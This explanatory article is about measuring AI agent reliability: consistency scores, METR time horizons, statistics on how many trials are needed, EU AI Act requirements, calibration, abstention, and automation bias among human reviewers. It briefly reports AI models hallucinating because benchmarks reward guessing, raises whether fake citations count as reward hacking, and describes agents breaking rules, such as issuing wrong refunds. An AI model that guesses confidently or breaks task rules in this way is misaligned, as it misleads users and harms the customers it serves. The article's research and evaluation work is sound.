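The final version again found that reliability improved much less than accuracy, this time over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 had a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to *Agent*, Princeton University's page on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

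Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but rephrasing an instruction sharply reduced the accuracy of several models on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

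The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. These ranges are not directly comparable. Most agents already scored above 0.9 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise, which makes progress look slower than it was.

Predictability has the opposite problem because the Brier score used to measure it can rise with accuracy alone. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs on τ-bench. If it had stated 79.5% confidence after every task, it would have scored 0.837. Its actual score was 0.844, so its confidence ratings were barely more informative than its average success rate.

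The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Even the separate safety score can mislead, because it combines how often an agent breaks rules with how severe the violations are. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96, which looks excellent even though its violations were fairly serious.

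The final version also fixed leaks in the GAIA test. Agents could previously find the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host the benchmark. Some of the accuracy reported in the preprint may have come from these leaks, so a comparison of the two versions would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, an objection they answer with their threshold of 99.9% or more. Third, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve at a reasonable pace. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the trend will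 continue this way, because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The tests are also narrow, covering two benchmarks with one set of supporting software for each, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose more formal statistical methods for checking whether an agent behaves the same way when an input is reworded without changing its meaning.

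### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The research organisation METR measures how an AI agent's success depends on task length, defined as the time a human expert needs to complete the task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

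METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

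On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two values give a *b* of about 0.58, which is enough to extend the curve to higher success rates.

| Chance of success | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | about 7 min (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

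The seven-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 50% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Still, the table shows why a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can leave an agent alone with several hours of work.

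METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at similar rates, and the 50% horizon had been doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If the trend continued, models would do tasks of nearly five hours with 80% success about 14 months after they could do them with 50% success.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such projections. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending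 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The extrapolated rows in the table cross this flat stretch, which makes them even less certain.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Over six runs, that is a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. GPT-5 was closer to the steady agent than you would guess from its horizon, but a user would still need to know which third a task belonged to.

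### Newer horizons and messier work

METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the best models well. In May 2026, it reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also cautions that the tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they come with full instructions and a result that software can score. Agents do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result.

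In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's tests. The round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

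Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's benchmark. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Employees choose which work to give an agent, and that choice may change as the agents improve, so OpenAI's figures and METR's don't measure the same thing. The difference is still consistent with METR's warning about messy tasks.

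### How many trials show that a failure is rare

A deployer may need to know that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses. If the system fails in each trial with probability *q*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

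(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
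| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |

Demonstrating the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for unsupervised high-stakes work would thus take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials. Existing agent benchmarks are far smaller. An agent that solved all 26 of the τ-bench tasks could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks.

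The calculation applies separately to each group for which reliability must be shown. Suppose a hospital wants to show that harmful translation errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 discharge instructions in Spanish, Vietnamese and Somali. It needs about 3,000 translations in each language, all free of harmful errors. If it instead tests 3,000 documents in total, in the proportions its patients need, a language with a 1% share gets only 30 of them, and even if none contains a harmful error, the failure rate in that language could still be almost 10%.

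### What breaks the rule of three

The limit holds only for inputs like those in the trials. If a company tests an agent on polite, complete requests but its customers write in fragments, 3,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of how often the agent will fail those customers. Inputs can also change after the test, for example when a new disease brings new medical terms.

The trials must be independent too. Running 300 tasks ten times each gives 3,000 results, but if the agent does the same thing every time, they count as only 300. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1%, not 0.1%. In use, dependence can also turn one rare error into many, as when a single false road closure misdirected every driver on the A9.

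A trial counts as clean only if a reviewer or an automatic judge would have noticed a failure. If they miss half of all failures, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 apparently clean trials. This is a serious problem for translation and text recognition, where errors can easily go unnoticed and checking a result properly can take as long as producing it by hand.

After a software update, earlier trials count as direct evidence only if the change did not affect the behaviour tested. Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals because newer models are not always more reliable. At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take two days, which is practical for every release. The 300,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take seven months, and by then the provider may well have replaced the model.

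### What safety engineering adds to testing

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the limits of testing software that must almost never fail. If a program has run for some period without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a one-half chance of running that long again without failure. The same applies to separate trials, so after 3,000 without a failure, the next 3,000 have about an even chance of including one.

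Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish such low rates. They also thought other evidence, such as a good development process or mathematical proof of parts of the program, adds only limited confidence.

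Safety engineers therefore combine tests with design rules that limit the harm a failure can cause. They analyse in advance how each part can fail, add backups and warnings, and require stricter development processes where a failure would be more serious.

Limiting the harm from each error can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a company would accept one wrong refund in 1,000 if refunds could reach $5,000. If it caps the agent's refunds at $50, the same expected loss allows one wrong refund in ten. The company could show that the agent meets this limit with about 30 error-free trials instead of 3,000, although customers might object to the errors long before the losses became a problem.

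Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, which makes "failure" ambiguous, and because nobody can list all the requests and web pages it will meet. They present their twelve measures as a practical start and accept that formal definitions should eventually follow. A company can make the classical definition usable now by restricting its agent to a few kinds of request and a fixed set of tools.

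### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. In the system's instructions, providers must state its accuracy level and the measure they used. The article also calls for resilience to errors and faults, which backup systems may provide.

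Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no number of test runs. A provider could truthfully declare 90% accuracy for either the erratic agent or the steady one. The requirement that systems perform consistently could distinguish them, but the article doesn't specify how to measure consistency. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

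These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and some police and border work. Ordinary navigation apps and translation websites are generally not considered high-risk. The Act's introduction gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that may fall outside the high-risk rules, so a translation program used in an asylum case may not be covered.

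The EU postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

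## Catching errors with confidence scores, cross-checks and human review

Even a system that completes thousands of trials without failure will make some mistakes in use. People who can't check every output need a way to choose which ones to check.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones, and even a perfectly calibrated system can have none.

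Suppose two programs each read 1,000 invoices and get 900 right. Program A reports 90% confidence on every invoice, while program B reports either 99% or 54%.

| Program | Stated confidence | Invoices | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| B | 54% | 200 | 108 | 92 |

Both programs are perfectly calibrated. If staff have time to check 200 invoices, program A's scores don't help them choose which ones, so they will come across about 20 of the 100 errors. With program B, they check the 200 doubtful invoices and come across 92.

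Some real systems behave like program A but aren't even calibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9% but got 55.6% right. Lowering every score to 55.6% would make the model calibrated but no more useful for choosing what to check. The way confidence was calculated from very short answers may explain part of this result.

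Developers can often repair calibration by comparing confidence scores with results on a test set and rescaling the scores, but this doesn't change which answers rank highest. Researchers at Princeton University found that the calibration of recent AI agents had improved noticeably, while their discrimination had stagnated or in some cases worsened.

### Answering fewer questions

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate on those cases. Program B has a risk of 10% if it answers everything and 1% if it answers only the 800 invoices above its confidence threshold. Coverage and risk mean little separately, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat low coverage as a failure unless the risk is also reported.

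Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple form of selective prediction in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they weren't. The table shows results without and with this check, calculated from the paper's average scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate when it answered |
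|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about four wrong answers for every right one it removed from GPT-5, and two for every right one from Gemini. That is worthwhile for anyone who can look up the unanswered questions elsewhere. The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and 13% of the answers Gemini still gave were wrong.

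### Why benchmarks reward guessing

The consistency check made all four models worse when judged by accuracy alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring helps hallucinations persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, as with unreadable characters under the character error rate. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

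Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

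*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

In the 2026 experiment, models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, and the consistency check now improved every model's score. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. Including the rule in the question therefore did not make the models reliable at assessing their own answers.

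The theory also covers facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text. Later training can teach it to abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't measure them separately. The argument about guessing is also stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a random pick may be right, than for open questions, where a guess helps only if the model has some idea of the answer (*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026)).

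Ackermann and Emanuilov argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and not from incentives. In their account, a transformer continues text from statistical associations and can't detect that it lacks a fact, so better incentives change only the style of its output, and preventing hallucination requires an outside check. In their own experiments, a program that compared claims with a structured database blocked every false answer.

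The negative scores support Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubts about how well models recognise their own ignorance. But they also claim that a transformer has no internal means of withholding an answer, even though Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, disagrees with them, arguing that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov's database check can confirm only facts that somebody has entered.

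Abstaining also has drawbacks. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that it would spoil the product for users, and the increase in Gemini's unanswered questions from 1% to 30% shows why a company might hesitate. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer could abstain so often that their accuracy stopped improving. When only right answers were rewarded, the models stopped abstaining entirely.

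### Checks on text recognition

OCR software can give each character a confidence score, so that a clerk needs to check only the characters with low scores. This works for smudged letters, where several readings fit about equally well. It misses characters that look clean but are wrong, such as the 8s that Xerox scanners substituted for 6s.

For vision-language models, the nearest equivalent is the probability of each token. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities with other signals on questions about text in images. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2, a set of about 10,000 questions with partial credit for partly correct answers. The coverage figures are derived from the paper's other scores.

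| When the model answers | Coverage | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 44% |
| Token probability is high | 23% | 73% |
| Five sampled answers are similar | 16% | 87% |

The 87% covers only the 16% of questions the model answered. Token probability led to the right decision (answering when correct, abstaining when wrong) 67% of the time, but refusing every question would have been right 56% of the time. Asking the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 5 gave only 59%.

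A model's stated confidence may have little to do with what it read. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written perception and reasoning and compared the confidence it then stated. The model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in 64–73% of cases. The share rose to 70–79% after training meant to improve calibration.

Yao and colleagues trained small classifiers on the network's internal values to decide when the model should decline to answer. Their method improved these decisions by 7.6% over the best other method. Customers who reach a model only through a company's website can't use this approach because they don't have access to the internal values.

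A second reading by another model catches mistakes that the two don't share, but similar models often make the same ones, so a different kind of system may be more useful. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. The models sometimes repeated text endlessly or wrote in the wrong script, but the traditional programs did not. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every model strayed further from the printed text than either traditional program. Comparing the two kinds of transcript should therefore expose many rewritten words, although on a bad scan most disagreements may be the traditional program's mistakes.

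Simple rules can catch errors that look normal. If an invoice lists $65 and $20 and the software reads the 65 as 85, the items no longer add up to the printed total of $85. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so misreading any one digit causes a mismatch, but an invented number still passes about one time in ten. Neither rule detects a misread customer name, and a total can also fail to match because the invoice's writer added wrong.

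### Checks on translations

Quality estimation scores a translation by comparing it only with the source text, so it can run before anyone reads the result. A hospital could send low-scoring translations to an editor and release the others. WMT (2025) ran a competition for such tools with three tasks: predicting the score human raters would give a passage, marking the errors and their severity, and correcting the text with as few changes as possible. It also invited researchers to submit examples on which the tools fail.

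These tools can catch missing or garbled sentences, but they also fail systematically. CometKiwi, for example, gave overly high scores to a translation system that did very badly in Egyptian Arabic. An editor who saw only low-scoring translations could have missed that system's errors.

A rule-based program can also check that every number in the source appears in the translation, which would catch "15 ml" in place of "5 ml". It has to allow for differences in how languages write numbers, or it will raise false alarms.

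### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day will encounter ten errors a day if the system is 90% accurate, but one every ten days if it is 99.9% accurate. After a week without an error, careful reading seems like wasted effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention, and adds that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible.

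The remaining errors also look different from the ones reviewers expect. Someone used to correcting "tbe" will notice strange spellings but may miss "Ann Walsh" in place of "Ann Marsh", because both names look normal. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, can make such errors even harder to catch. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag.

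If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as a system becomes more accurate, the number of undetected errors can fall or rise. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and the share of errors reviewers catch drops from 80% to 40%. Undetected errors fall from 20 to 6 per 1,000 outputs. If accuracy rises only to 96% with the same drop in detection, they increase to 24.

### Experiments on automation bias

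*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. People may defer to advice of any kind, though. In an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

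*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with an assistant that cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam questions. They then saw the assistant's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

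| Physician's behaviour | No source seemed to support the assistant | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the assistant's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the assistant was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians resisted wrong advice well unless a source seemed to back it up. The groups in the bottom row are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random, so these questions may have been harder. Still, the difference is large enough that treating a citation as proof is risky.

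The study's counts also imply that the assistant alone was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

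AI advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-supported assessments by pathology experts. By following the AI, the experts corrected 29 wrong judgements but abandoned 38 correct ones, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A team of reviewers could therefore catch more errors without extra staff if the interface showed the scanned word beside the transcript and let them change it with one keystroke.

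Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But the dermatology physicians still gave up right answers even though they had answered first. Explanations help when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. In one study cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even with visual explanations.

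### General warnings and the Air Canada case

A notice such as "AI responses may include mistakes" has the same weakness as program A's constant 90%. It appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it gives people no reason to check one answer over another. It might make people more cautious in general, but then they would also doubt right answers. The labelling experiment did not test warnings, but its result suggests that a notice will do little if checking still takes a lot of work. A specific warning, such as one about election deadlines, would at least help people choose which answers to check.

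A warning also doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused the refund.

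In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's reply to a customer. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

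The decision does not establish whether a clear warning would have protected Air Canada, which relied on contract terms but never submitted them. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision and advises companies to train their tools to be accurate and to warn consumers of the tools' limitations.

### Two workflows with the same accuracy

Suppose two offices each process 10,000 invoices with software that reads 96% of the amounts correctly. One office's software always gives an amount, while the other's leaves the amount blank when it is unsure, and blanks count as failures in its accuracy figure. Each office has time to handle 300 invoices by hand. Reviewers notice 80% of the wrong amounts they check, and staff who fill in blanks get 2% of them wrong.

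| | Always gives an amount | Leaves gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right amounts | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Gaps | 0 | 300 |
| Wrong amounts | 400 | 100 |
| Invoices handled by staff | 300 chosen at random | the 300 gaps |
| Wrong amounts corrected | about 10 | 0 |
| New mistakes by staff | 0 | 6 |
| Undetected wrong amounts | about 390 | 106 |

To get down to 106 undetected errors by random checking, the office without gaps would have to review about 9,200 of its 10,000 invoices.
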